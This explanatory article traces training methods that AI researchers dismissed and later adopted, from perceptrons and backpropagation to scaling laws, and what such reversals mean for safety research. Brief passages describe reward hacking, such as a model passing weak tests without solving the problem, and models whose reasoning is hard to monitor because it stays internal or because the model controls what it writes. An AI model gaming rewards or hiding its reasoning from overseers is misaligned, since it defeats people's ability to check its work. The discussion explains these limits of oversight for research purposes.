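# Training methods that AI researchers doubted and later adopted, and how safety research can plan for such reversals

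## What a training method is and what it means for consensus to reverse

A training method is a procedure for setting or adjusting a machine learning model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. It includes the data the model learns from and the signal that marks one output as better than another. Several times, most AI researchers have thought a training method unpromising, and the leading systems have later depended on it. This happened with neural networks, scaling up language models, reinforcement learning for language, and step-by-step reasoning in text.

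Consensus on a training method reverses when a method that most researchers doubted or ignored becomes standard, or when a standard method drops out of use. Reversals matter to AI safety research because it can take years and often assumes that AI will be built in a particular way. The history therefore raises the questions of how often and why consensus has reversed, and what safety researchers should do when they cannot know which method comes next.

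### Neural networks and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function that consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. The weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters, and nobody writes them by hand. Training usually starts from random values. The training program runs the network on some examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the outputs are wrong. It then works out the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Finally it moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

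θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. Gradient descent repeats this step over a very large number of examples. Developers use refined versions of the rule, but the stages of training a language model differ mainly in what L measures and which examples they use.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To generate an answer, a program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

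### How developers build a leading model in 2026

The companies with the strongest models publish little about how they train them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, but only two paragraphs describe training. Anthropic pretrained the models on a proprietary mix of web text, other datasets and synthetic data, then post-trained and fine-tuned them. Detailed accounts are available for open models. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents every stage of training for a model with 375 billion parameters, which ranks first or second among five comparable open models on most tests of coding and using software tools.

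Pretraining is the first and largest stage. It starts with randomly set parameters and an enormous body of text, which was 15.1 trillion tokens for K2-Horizon and 33 trillion for the largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), which has 1.6 trillion parameters. During pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Because this stage takes most of the computing power, the K2 Team settled the main choices beforehand by running small experiments and extrapolating the results. The best-known tool for such extrapolation is a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and computing power.

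Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a model with further training, answers in one sentence and adds Bush's dates in office.

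Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, in which the base model keeps learning to predict the next token but on more carefully chosen text. For K2-Horizon, this text came to 1.9 trillion tokens. The K2 Team used the stage to lengthen the input the model can handle from 32,000 tokens to 512,000, and to introduce records of AI agents at work. Agents are models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line. The result is still a base model, but it is better prepared for long tasks. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) note in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that frontier models now commonly include mid-training and that developers have published little about how they build it.

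Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. One method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with good answers written by people or other models. The loss is again next-token prediction, but counted only over the answer. The resulting model answers in the manner of these demonstrations. *The Paradigm* (jbetker, 2025) explains a weakness of this imitation. Competent authors rarely land in the odd situations that a model's own mistakes create, so their demonstrations include few examples of how to recover. This argument is based on how the training works, not on a measurement, but it gives one reason to let a model learn from its own attempts.

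Reinforcement learning (RL) is a training method. The model tries many outputs on a set of tasks, each output is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This resembles animal training. Harvard's *Pivotal role of reinforcement learning in modern large language models* gives the example of a rat that gets a treat whenever it presses a lever after a light comes on, and in time presses as soon as the light appears. The trained model has whatever habits scored well, so the main design choice is where the score comes from.

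In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second network, the reward model, which learns from people's preferences. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. If r is the reward model's score, the probability that answer A beats answer B is

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability: equal scores give 50%, and a large lead gives nearly 100%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The language model then learns to maximise

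average r − β × (distance from the fine-tuned model)

The second term, which Lambert and others call the KL penalty, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without such a penalty, the model can drift towards text that the reward model scores too highly. This is a case of reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

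Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing a number or running tests on code. This removes one source of error, but a model may still hack the reward by passing weak tests without solving the problem. RLVR is the usual way to make a reasoning model, which is a language model trained with RL to write a long chain of thought (intermediate reasoning in text) before it answers.

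For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five copies of the mid-trained model with RL, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It merged their parameters into a single model in a few minutes, then used supervised fine-tuning to repair the gaps that tests revealed. The RL took 4.7 days and the fine-tuning took 8.6 days. DeepSeek-AI instead fine-tuned each specialist before applying RL, then trained one student model to match the specialists' output probabilities on text the student wrote. DeepSeek-R1, the model that made RL for reasoning famous in 2025, alternated between fine-tuning and RL, going through each twice, so *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the frontier recipe as a loop.

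The recipe keeps changing, too. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe a recipe of fine-tuning, a reward model and RL in 2022, simpler methods that learn directly from preference pairs in 2024, large-scale RLVR in 2025, and merging many specialist models in 2026. They judge that it changed more in the latest year than in the three before. The computing power used for RL has also changed. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put the computing power used for RL on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, R1's experimental forerunner, at 3.75% of that used for its pretraining. They also cite a more than tenfold rise in RL computing power between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

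### What dismissal can mean

People may say that a field dismissed a method when researchers tested and rejected it, when nobody seriously tried it, or when the tests were too small to show what it could do. How much confidence the dismissal deserves depends on which of these happened.

A failed test is the best evidence against a method, but it only covers the set-up that was tested. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, followed seven open-source software packages for RL on language models and found a small reversal in one of them. In June 2025 a developer of Nvidia's package NeMo-RL added a correction to its handling of the KL penalty, saw no gain in experiments and withdrew it. A year later the package began applying the correction in every run that uses the penalty. Teams working at the same time also disagree about methods. The developers of the model MiniMax-M1 tried "clip-higher",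 which lets a single update raise a token's probability further than before, and did not keep it. The developers of LongCat-Flash-Thinking used it, and all seven packages offer it.

Neglect is far more common than rejection, at least among RL methods for language models. Pan counted 1,598 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 that proposed a general RL method for language models. Only 37 of the methods reached any of the seven packages. Of the other 1,561, the packages' maintainers publicly declined or redirected 12, while about 95% never came up in the packages' public discussions. The papers' own authors had tried their methods, and other people may have discussed some of them privately. But a lack of public discussion is almost no evidence of whether a method works, and a historian who treats it as rejection will count many more rejections than took place.

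Tests at too small a scale mislead in a way that mathematics can show. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on RL experiments and found that success on unseen mathematics problems follows an S-shaped curve in computing power C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling that the method approaches, C_mid is the amount of computing at which it has made half of its gain, and B sets how steeply it climbs. Two methods can differ in ceiling and in speed, so their curves can cross. In an invented example with R₀ = 0 and B = 1, method Quick has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half of it after 1,000 processor-hours, while method Slow has a ceiling of 60% and needs 4,000 hours to reach half. At 1,000 hours Quick solves 25% of the problems and Slow 12%, so a sensible researcher with that budget would drop Slow. The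 curves cross at 14,000 hours, and at 100,000 hours Slow solves about 58% and Quick about 50%.

Khatri and colleagues observed such changes of rank among real recipes. They also offer a partial remedy, which is to fit a curve to the early part of a run and extrapolate. In their largest experiment, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the next 50,000. But the fits become reliable only after about 1,500 hours, which is more compute than many academic groups have, and there is no curve to extrapolate if a method fails outright on a small model. Comparisons can also stop at too early a stage of training. Singhal and colleagues found that the usual quick measures of a base model did not reliably predict its quality after post-training, so a change to mid-training might look worthless until someone runs the whole pipeline.

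When a training method fails a test, researchers cannot tell from the result whether it will never work or does not work yet. They can find out only by trying it again later under different conditions, which is why many of the field's past conclusions looked sound at the time.

### Signs that a field has adopted a method

Adoption, like dismissal, is ambiguous, because observers can judge it by the number of papers on a method, citations, what researchers say they believe, or whether the leading models use it.

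*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts papers by topic and year. Such counts show what researchers spend their time on, but much of that work is never used in practice. Over five successive quarters, the number of new RL methods in Pan's sample rose from 72 to 386 per quarter, while the number added to any of the seven packages within 180 days stayed between 5 and 7.

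Citations measure attention from other authors, and they arrive late. Pan contrasts the RL packages with scikit-learn, a general machine learning library whose rule of thumb is to wait for three years and 200 citations before adding an algorithm. When the RL packages added a method, they typically did so about 30 days after its paper appeared, before citations could have been very informative.

Researchers' stated opinions are the most direct evidence of consensus, but researchers can be wrong about what their colleagues think. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in language processing a few months before the release of ChatGPT, asking for their own views and for predictions of the group's answers. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their peers believed scaling could solve real-world problems, and they underestimated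 support for building linguistic structure into models. So "the consensus" of a given year may refer to what most researchers believed or to what most of them thought their colleagues believed.

Use in leading models is the sign that matters most for safety, since the risks come from the systems that companies build. It is also the hardest to observe. Pan read the technical reports of 13 large open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and looked for 13 RL methods that at least three packages offer. The reports mention 8 of them. None mentions REINFORCE++, for example, though five packages offer it. Some reports give almost no detail, so a model's developers may have used a method without reporting it. Even so, the test of whether a reversal has taken place has to be use in leading models. Papers, citations and surveys are better evidence of what researchers thought beforehand.

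### How a safety agenda can depend on a training method

A safety agenda is a programme of research aimed at making advanced AI safe. Many agendas depend on a method assumption, which is a claim about how future AI will be trained or built. For example, reading a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour works only if the model reasons in text. Developers could instead train models for latent reasoning, which is multi-step computation that a model carries out in its internal numbers and never writes down. Overseers could not then follow that reasoning by reading text, however good their tools were.

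The assumption can also weaken gradually. Monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect a model's misbehaviour from what it writes and does, may fall while the model still writes out its reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. By contrast, a permission system that stops an agent from opening certain files does not depend on the agent reasoning in text.

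## Neural networks, from rejection to dominance, 1969–2012

For much of the period from 1969 to 2012, most AI researchers considered neural networks a minor or discredited approach. The dispute began with the perceptron, a neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. Rosenblatt's Mark I machine, built with US military money, had a 400-pixel camera, 512 intermediate units and 8 outputs. Each intermediate unit received input from up to 40 pixels through fixed connections. Training changed only the weights between the intermediate units and the outputs, so the perceptron counts as a single-layer network. Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of those weights solves a task, the training rule will find one in a finite number of steps. His proof did not establish which tasks have such a setting.

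### Why one layer of weights is not enough

The exclusive-or function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a single unit receives both inputs and outputs 1 whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. To compute exclusive-or, it has to meet four conditions:

- inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t
- inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t
- inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t
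- inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t ≥ t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition. No weights meet all the conditions, so more training cannot help.

One hidden unit, meaning a unit between the inputs and the output, removes the problem. The book chapter *Learning Internal Representations* (1986) gives a network in which the hidden unit h turns on only when both inputs are on, and then reduces the output unit's total by 2:

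| x₁ | x₂ | h (on if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5) | x₁ + x₂ − 2h | Output (on if the total > 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### What Minsky and Papert proved

When Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons* in 1969, neural network researchers already knew about the exclusive-or problem and that hidden units would solve it. In a popular story, the book nevertheless destroyed the field by pointing out the problem. Rosenblatt's machine could compute the exclusive-or of two pixels if one of its intermediate units received both. Minsky and Papert's theorems were about how much of the image such a unit has to receive.

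Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of black pixels is odd or even only if at least one intermediate unit receives every pixel. This task, called parity, extends exclusive-or to many inputs. They also studied connectedness, which is whether the black pixels form a single piece. For this task, at least one unit must receive a number of pixels that grows without limit as the image grows, reaching many hundreds for an image of 100 by 100. Perceptrons were attractive because they combined many local observations that each took little computation, an advantage that is lost if a unit has to receive most of the image. Minsky and Papert also showed that an ordinary computer program could do both tasks with very little memory.

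Their simplest proof, for units that each receive one small patch of the image, has the same form as the exclusive-or argument. It starts with a long figure in two pieces. A small change at the left end joins the pieces, and so does a small change at the right end, but both changes together leave the figure in two pieces again. Because no patch covers both ends, the effects of the two changes on the output unit's total add up. Each change alone must push the total over the threshold, so both together push it higher still, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as connected.

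None of these results covered networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to such networks "is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

### What readers took them to have proved

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, found that many readers drew a much broader conclusion from the proofs, namely that neural networks could make no further progress and that AI had to abandon them. He attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. By the late 1960s symbolic AI had its own institutions, funding and authorities, and the belief that there was no serious alternative helped to justify them.

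The chronology supports Olazaran, since most of the damage came before *Perceptrons* appeared. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966, and moved to a robot based on symbolic methods. Bernard Widrow, who led another of the main groups, had turned to signal processing. Rosenblatt continued, but the Office of Naval Research typically gave grants of $40,000 to $50,000, while the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, could spend millions and had chosen symbolic AI. Papert later acknowledged that he and Minsky wrote the book partly because they saw funds going to work they considered misleading.

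Rosenblatt's colleague David Block published a reply in 1970, pointing out that people cannot judge parity at a glance either, and that perceptron researchers had only ever regarded the single-layer machine as a first step. He was right on the second point, but he could not offer a reliable way to train machines with more layers, and Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. According to *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, discussion of neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert site, Papert complains that the standard history of these events gives him a part in a fairy tale.

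The sociological explanation accounts well for how far the verdict spread, but the technical obstacle was also real. In 1969 the field had no good method for training hidden units.

### Backpropagation

The difficulty was working out how much each hidden unit contributed to an error. The training data specify what the output units should produce, but not what the hidden units should. And when a unit's output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, a slight change in a weight usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the weight unchanged.

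Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used units whose output y rises smoothly from 0 to 1. They could then work out each hidden unit's share of the error E from the layer above it:

∂E/∂yᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · yⱼ(1 − yⱼ) · ∂E/∂yⱼ

The left side is how much the error would change if hidden unit i produced slightly more. The sum runs over the units j that receive its output, and wⱼᵢ is the weight from i to j. At the top of the network, ∂E/∂y is the output minus the desired output. The program then applies the formula one layer at a time, back towards the inputs, and obtains the gradient for every weight in a single pass. David Parker and Yann LeCun found versions of the procedure independently, and earlier forms go back to the 1960s.

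The demonstrations were tiny. One network learned to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical, using two hidden units and 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. Another learned family relationships from two family trees, one English and one Italian. It trained on 100 of 104 facts, such as who is whose aunt, and got the remaining four right. One of its hidden units came to encode which generation a person belonged to, although the training data did not label generations. This was evidence that training could find useful features by itself, which the perceptron's fixed connections had ruled out.

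Critics also objected that gradient descent, because it moves downhill, might stop in a local minimum, a dip in the loss that is not the lowest point. Rumelhart and colleagues could not guarantee that it wouldn't, but they reported that their networks very rarely got stuck anywhere much worse than the best solution, and only when a network had barely enough connections for its task. They suggested that extra connections add dimensions to the space of weights, which provide paths around the barriers that would otherwise trap gradient descent. That explanation fits later experience with very large networks, but in 1986 it rested on a few toy problems.

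Backpropagation soon became the most popular way of training multilayer networks. At Bell Labs, LeCun and others applied it to handwritten digits, and from 1996 NCR used the resulting system in commercial cheque-reading machines. Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, first published in 1995, gave neural networks one chapter out of 27.

### Support vector machines and the second decline

The next rejection came from within machine learning. A support vector machine, which Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik described in its standard form in 1995, separates two classes with a flat boundary, as a perceptron does. Of the possible boundaries, it chooses one that leaves a wide margin on both sides. To find it, a program minimises

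½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

Here w stands for the weights, and a smaller ‖w‖ means a wider margin. Each ξᵢ measures how far training example i falls inside or across the margin, and C sets the penalty for that. When the boundary between classes has to be curved, the program compares examples through a similarity function called a kernel, which has the same effect as drawing a flat boundary in a space with many more dimensions.

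Researchers had three good reasons to prefer support vector machines. First, training minimises a convex function, which is shaped like a single bowl, so any minimum it reaches is the lowest one. Two laboratories with the same data and settings get the same classifier, whereas a neural network's result depends on its random starting weights and on choices such as the step size. Second, the expected error on new data is guaranteed to be no greater than the expected share of training examples that fix the position of the boundary. If only 4% of them do, one can expect an error of about 4% at most. Third, the wide margin helped prevent overfitting, in which a model learns the accidents of its training data, at a time when datasets often held only a few thousand examples.

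Neural networks took more skill to build than support vector machines and had weaker theory behind them. Accuracy was much less decisive. When LeCun and colleagues compared methods on 60,000 handwritten digits in 1998, their best combination of neural networks had an error rate of 0.7%, and the best support vector machine 0.8%.

Opinion shifted a long way on this evidence. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, opens with the observation that neural networks had fallen out of favour over the previous five years. The three recalled that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading conference with "neural" in its name, had found that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. John Platt had himself devised a popular algorithm for training support vector machines. The paper's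 main advice was to get the largest training set possible, and the three researchers enlarged theirs by adding distorted copies of the digits.

### Layer-by-layer pretraining, a method that revived the field and then disappeared

Networks with many layers remained hard to train, partly because of the factor y(1 − y) in the backpropagation formula. This factor is never more than 0.25, so each layer can cut the gradient to a quarter or less unless large weights compensate. Over ten layers these factors multiply to less than one millionth, and the layers nearest the input hardly learn.

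In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh proposed training the layers one at a time, without labels. The first layer learned to model the images, the next learned to model the activity of the first, and so on. A final stage adjusted all the layers together. Their network misclassified 1.25% of the handwritten digits, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine that also had no built-in knowledge of images. The margin was small, but the result persuaded many people that deep networks, those with many layers, were worth another try. Language model pretraining shares the method's name and its use of unlabelled data, but it trains all the layers at once.

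Within a few years researchers found that they could do without layer-by-layer pretraining. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues reduced the error rate on the same digits to 0.35%, using large networks, distorted training images and ordinary backpropagation on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip designed for video games. In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio trained deep networks of rectified linear units, which output the sum of their weighted inputs when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The slope of such a unit is 1 whenever it is on, so the unit doesn't shrink the error signal passing back through it. With enough labelled data, these networks did as well without pretraining as with it.

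### The ImageNet result of 2012

In the 2012 competition based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. A program's answer for a test picture counted as an error if the right category was not among its five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won with an error rate of 15.3%, while the runner-up, which used hand-designed image features, had 26.2%. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven neural networks, but a single network had an error rate of only about 18%.

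Most of the winning method was old. It used a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Researchers had trained such networks with backpropagation since 1989. The competition offered 20 times as many training examples as the digit set, and they were much more varied. Two GPUs could train a network with 60 million parameters in five or six days. In a test, a smaller network reached the same training error six times faster with rectified linear units than with the older smooth units. To limit overfitting, Krizhevsky and colleagues trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the images and used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step.

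In "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton left out unsupervised pretraining to keep their experiments simple, but wrote that they expected it to help. So even the people who brought about the reversal were unsure which parts of their method mattered.

### Did neural networks win a hardware lottery?

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Training them consists largely of multiplying large matrices, which involves many independent calculations. Ordinary processors handle this badly because they work mostly in sequence and have limited memory bandwidth. Engineers built parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but most suited symbolic programs, and the rest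 had no consumer market to fund their development. Video games created a market for GPUs, and in the 2000s researchers found that the same chips could train neural networks. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. Hooker reports that a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Software had a similar influence. Until the mid-1990s AI students learned LISP and Prolog, languages well suited to logic and awkward for neural networks.

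The argument works best for the last years of this period. Cireşan's 2010 record came from an old algorithm on a fast chip, as one would expect if speed had been the obstacle. The argument works less well for 1969 to 1986. The symmetry experiment of Rumelhart and colleagues required 1,425 × 64 = 91,200 presentations to a network with 17 adjustable numbers. At roughly 100 operations per presentation, the total is about ten million operations, which a mainframe of the late 1960s could have completed in minutes. Computers in 1969 were therefore fast enough to show that hidden units can learn, but researchers lacked the procedure, or at least did not know that somebody had already worked out its mathematics. GPUs were not enough by themselves either, since Hooker cites their use for neural networks as early as 2004, and the result that changed most people's minds came eight years later and required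 a much larger dataset.

Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. She is mainly concerned about the future, because chips specialised for today's networks make it harder to try anything else. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this concern to the transformer, the network design behind most language models. If chipmakers optimise for transformers, alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in repeated steps, might look worse than they are.

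### The citation record

*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) measured the rivalry between neural networks and symbolic AI by searching the Web of Science database for each side's vocabulary. The search found 106,278 publications with neural network terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning", and 65,522 with symbolic terms such as "expert systems" and "Prolog". The paper then counted the works from each period that each group cited, and charted the ratio between the two counts. Broadly, neural networks lead at the start, symbolic AI overtakes them in the 1960s and stays ahead for decades, and neural networks come back in the 1990s.

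The chart shows the first rejection of neural networks but not the second. Neither list of search terms includes support vector machines, so the chart cannot show neural networks losing popularity to them around 2000. The ratio also rises when its denominator shrinks, and interest in expert systems collapsed after the 1980s. By this measure, neural networks recovered well over a decade before ImageNet, at a time when the NIPS organisers were noticing that the term "neural networks" put reviewers off.

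### How much of the early verdict was reasonable

Minsky and Papert's theorems were correct and gave good reason not to build larger single-layer machines. Their pessimism about deeper networks was a guess, and they labelled it as one. It was a fair guess in 1969, after a decade of attempts had produced no satisfactory training method. Treating it as a proven result was a mistake that mattered, because a field has little reason to fund research on a question it considers closed. A simple multilayer network can compute exclusive-or, so the obstacle was finding the weights, a problem the theorems did not address.

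The preference for support vector machines was better supported than the fear of local minima. On small datasets, support vector machines were about as accurate as neural networks, easier to reproduce and better understood, so a researcher with a few thousand examples and an ordinary computer was right to choose them. Rumelhart and colleagues had reported evidence against the fear of local minima in 1986, though nobody had tested their explanation on large networks. The evidence of the 1990s could not show how the two methods would compare with a hundred times more data. Simard and colleagues found a hint in 2003, when enlarging the training set helped them more than any other change they recommended.

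## Scaling, from minority view to standard practice, 2001–2026

Two years before Simard and colleagues advised getting the largest possible training set, Banko and Brill (2001) suggested in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* that language researchers would gain more from larger training sets than from comparing algorithms on small ones. This was an early form of the case for scaling, which means improving a model by increasing its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it (compute), with few changes to its design. By 2022 the leading laboratories had made scaling standard practice, though most of the language specialists who answered a survey that year thought their field overdid it.

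### Early measurements

Banko and Brill worked at Microsoft and wanted a better grammar checker. Before trying new algorithms, they measured how much existing ones would gain from more data. They trained four simple learning programs to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Edited text already contains the right choice, so nobody had to label it by hand. They used up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, far beyond the million or less that the field normally used. For "then" and "than", one program's accuracy rose from 96.2% with a million words to 98.8% with a billion, which removed two thirds of its errors.

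Banko and Brill acknowledged that few tasks in 2001 had free labels. When they let their programs label extra text themselves, accuracy rose a little and then fell. A follow-up, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, found that even a billion words of text did not give stable frequency estimates for some words. The case for scaling therefore rested on a narrow task. Next-token prediction later removed the main restriction, the lack of free labels, because any text supplies its own labels.

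Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, broadened the evidence. At the Chinese company Baidu they trained neural networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on steadily larger shares of the available data. In all four fields the error followed a power law:

error = k × m^(−s)

Here m is the number of training examples, k depends on the task and the design, and s is the steepness of the improvement. Theory had mostly predicted a steepness of 0.5 or 1, but the measured values were between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes four times as much data at a steepness of 0.5, and about 225 times as much at 0.128, the value for translation. Scaling was expensive, but a laboratory could now estimate the cost of an improvement in advance.

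Hestness and colleagues also found that better model designs lowered the error curve without making it steeper, so a better design had the same effect as multiplying the training data by a fixed factor. With very little data, models did hardly better than guessing, so experiments of that size were almost no help in predicting how a model would scale.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a broader claim about AI research from such observations, arguing that general methods that use computation far outperform methods that build in human knowledge. He reasoned that compute gets exponentially cheaper, but researchers plan as though their supply were fixed because a typical project is too short for the change to matter. With a fixed supply, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. It helps at first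 and satisfies the researcher, but the gains level off, and the added complexity tends to make extra compute harder to use.

Sutton's examples include chess, where a program based on massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much compute they get.

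Sutton's examples are all cases in which computation won. He did not count the compute-hungry methods that failed, so the essay cannot establish how often relying on computation succeeds. It also offers little help in choosing among general methods. The single-layer perceptron learned from data too, but no amount of compute would have let one unit learn exclusive-or. Modern vision systems, one of Sutton's own examples, still depend on some design. He notes that they use convolution, which builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. The essay is most persuasive as a warning that a method may lose at today's level of compute and win at the level available in ten years.

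### Scaling laws and GPT-3

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues extended the scaling measurements that Hestness and colleagues had made on earlier networks to transformers, over a much wider range. At OpenAI they trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens. When data and compute were plentiful, each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The network's shape mattered little by comparison, and changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

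"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended using most of any new compute to train a larger model, and stopping training well before the loss levelled off, because large models learned more from each token than small ones. For ten times the compute, it recommended a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, which followed this approach. It had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as any earlier transformer language model. The researchers gave it tasks without any further training, using prompts that contained only an instruction, one worked example, or as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Across 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose steadily with model size when the prompt held only an instruction, and faster when it held many examples. A power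 law for the loss could not have shown this, because it describes how well a model predicts text. GPT-3 was evidence that better prediction also made a model useful for tasks nobody had trained it to do.

### How Chinchilla corrected the recipe

Other laboratories built still larger models. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, yet both trained on about as much text as GPT-3, roughly 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked whether this was the best use of the compute. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

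L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss after training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. A and B set how large these two terms are, while a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, a = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and b = 0.2849.

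To test the formula, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The formula gives these values for the two models:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss, E | 1.693 | 1.693 |
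| Size penalty, A/N^a | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| Data penalty, B/D^b | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Predicted loss, L | 1.967 | 1.921 |

Gopher's data penalty is four times its size penalty, so it had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla, the smaller model, has a size penalty 0.032 higher than Gopher's and a data penalty 0.078 lower. The net improvement of 0.046 means that Chinchilla typically assigns the correct next token a probability about 5% higher than Gopher does.

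Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Professional-quality forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result, to be 63.4%. Chinchilla also needed much less computing power to run. The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla used an improved version of the optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters) and only two models of this size were compared, but experiments on smaller models supported the same conclusion.

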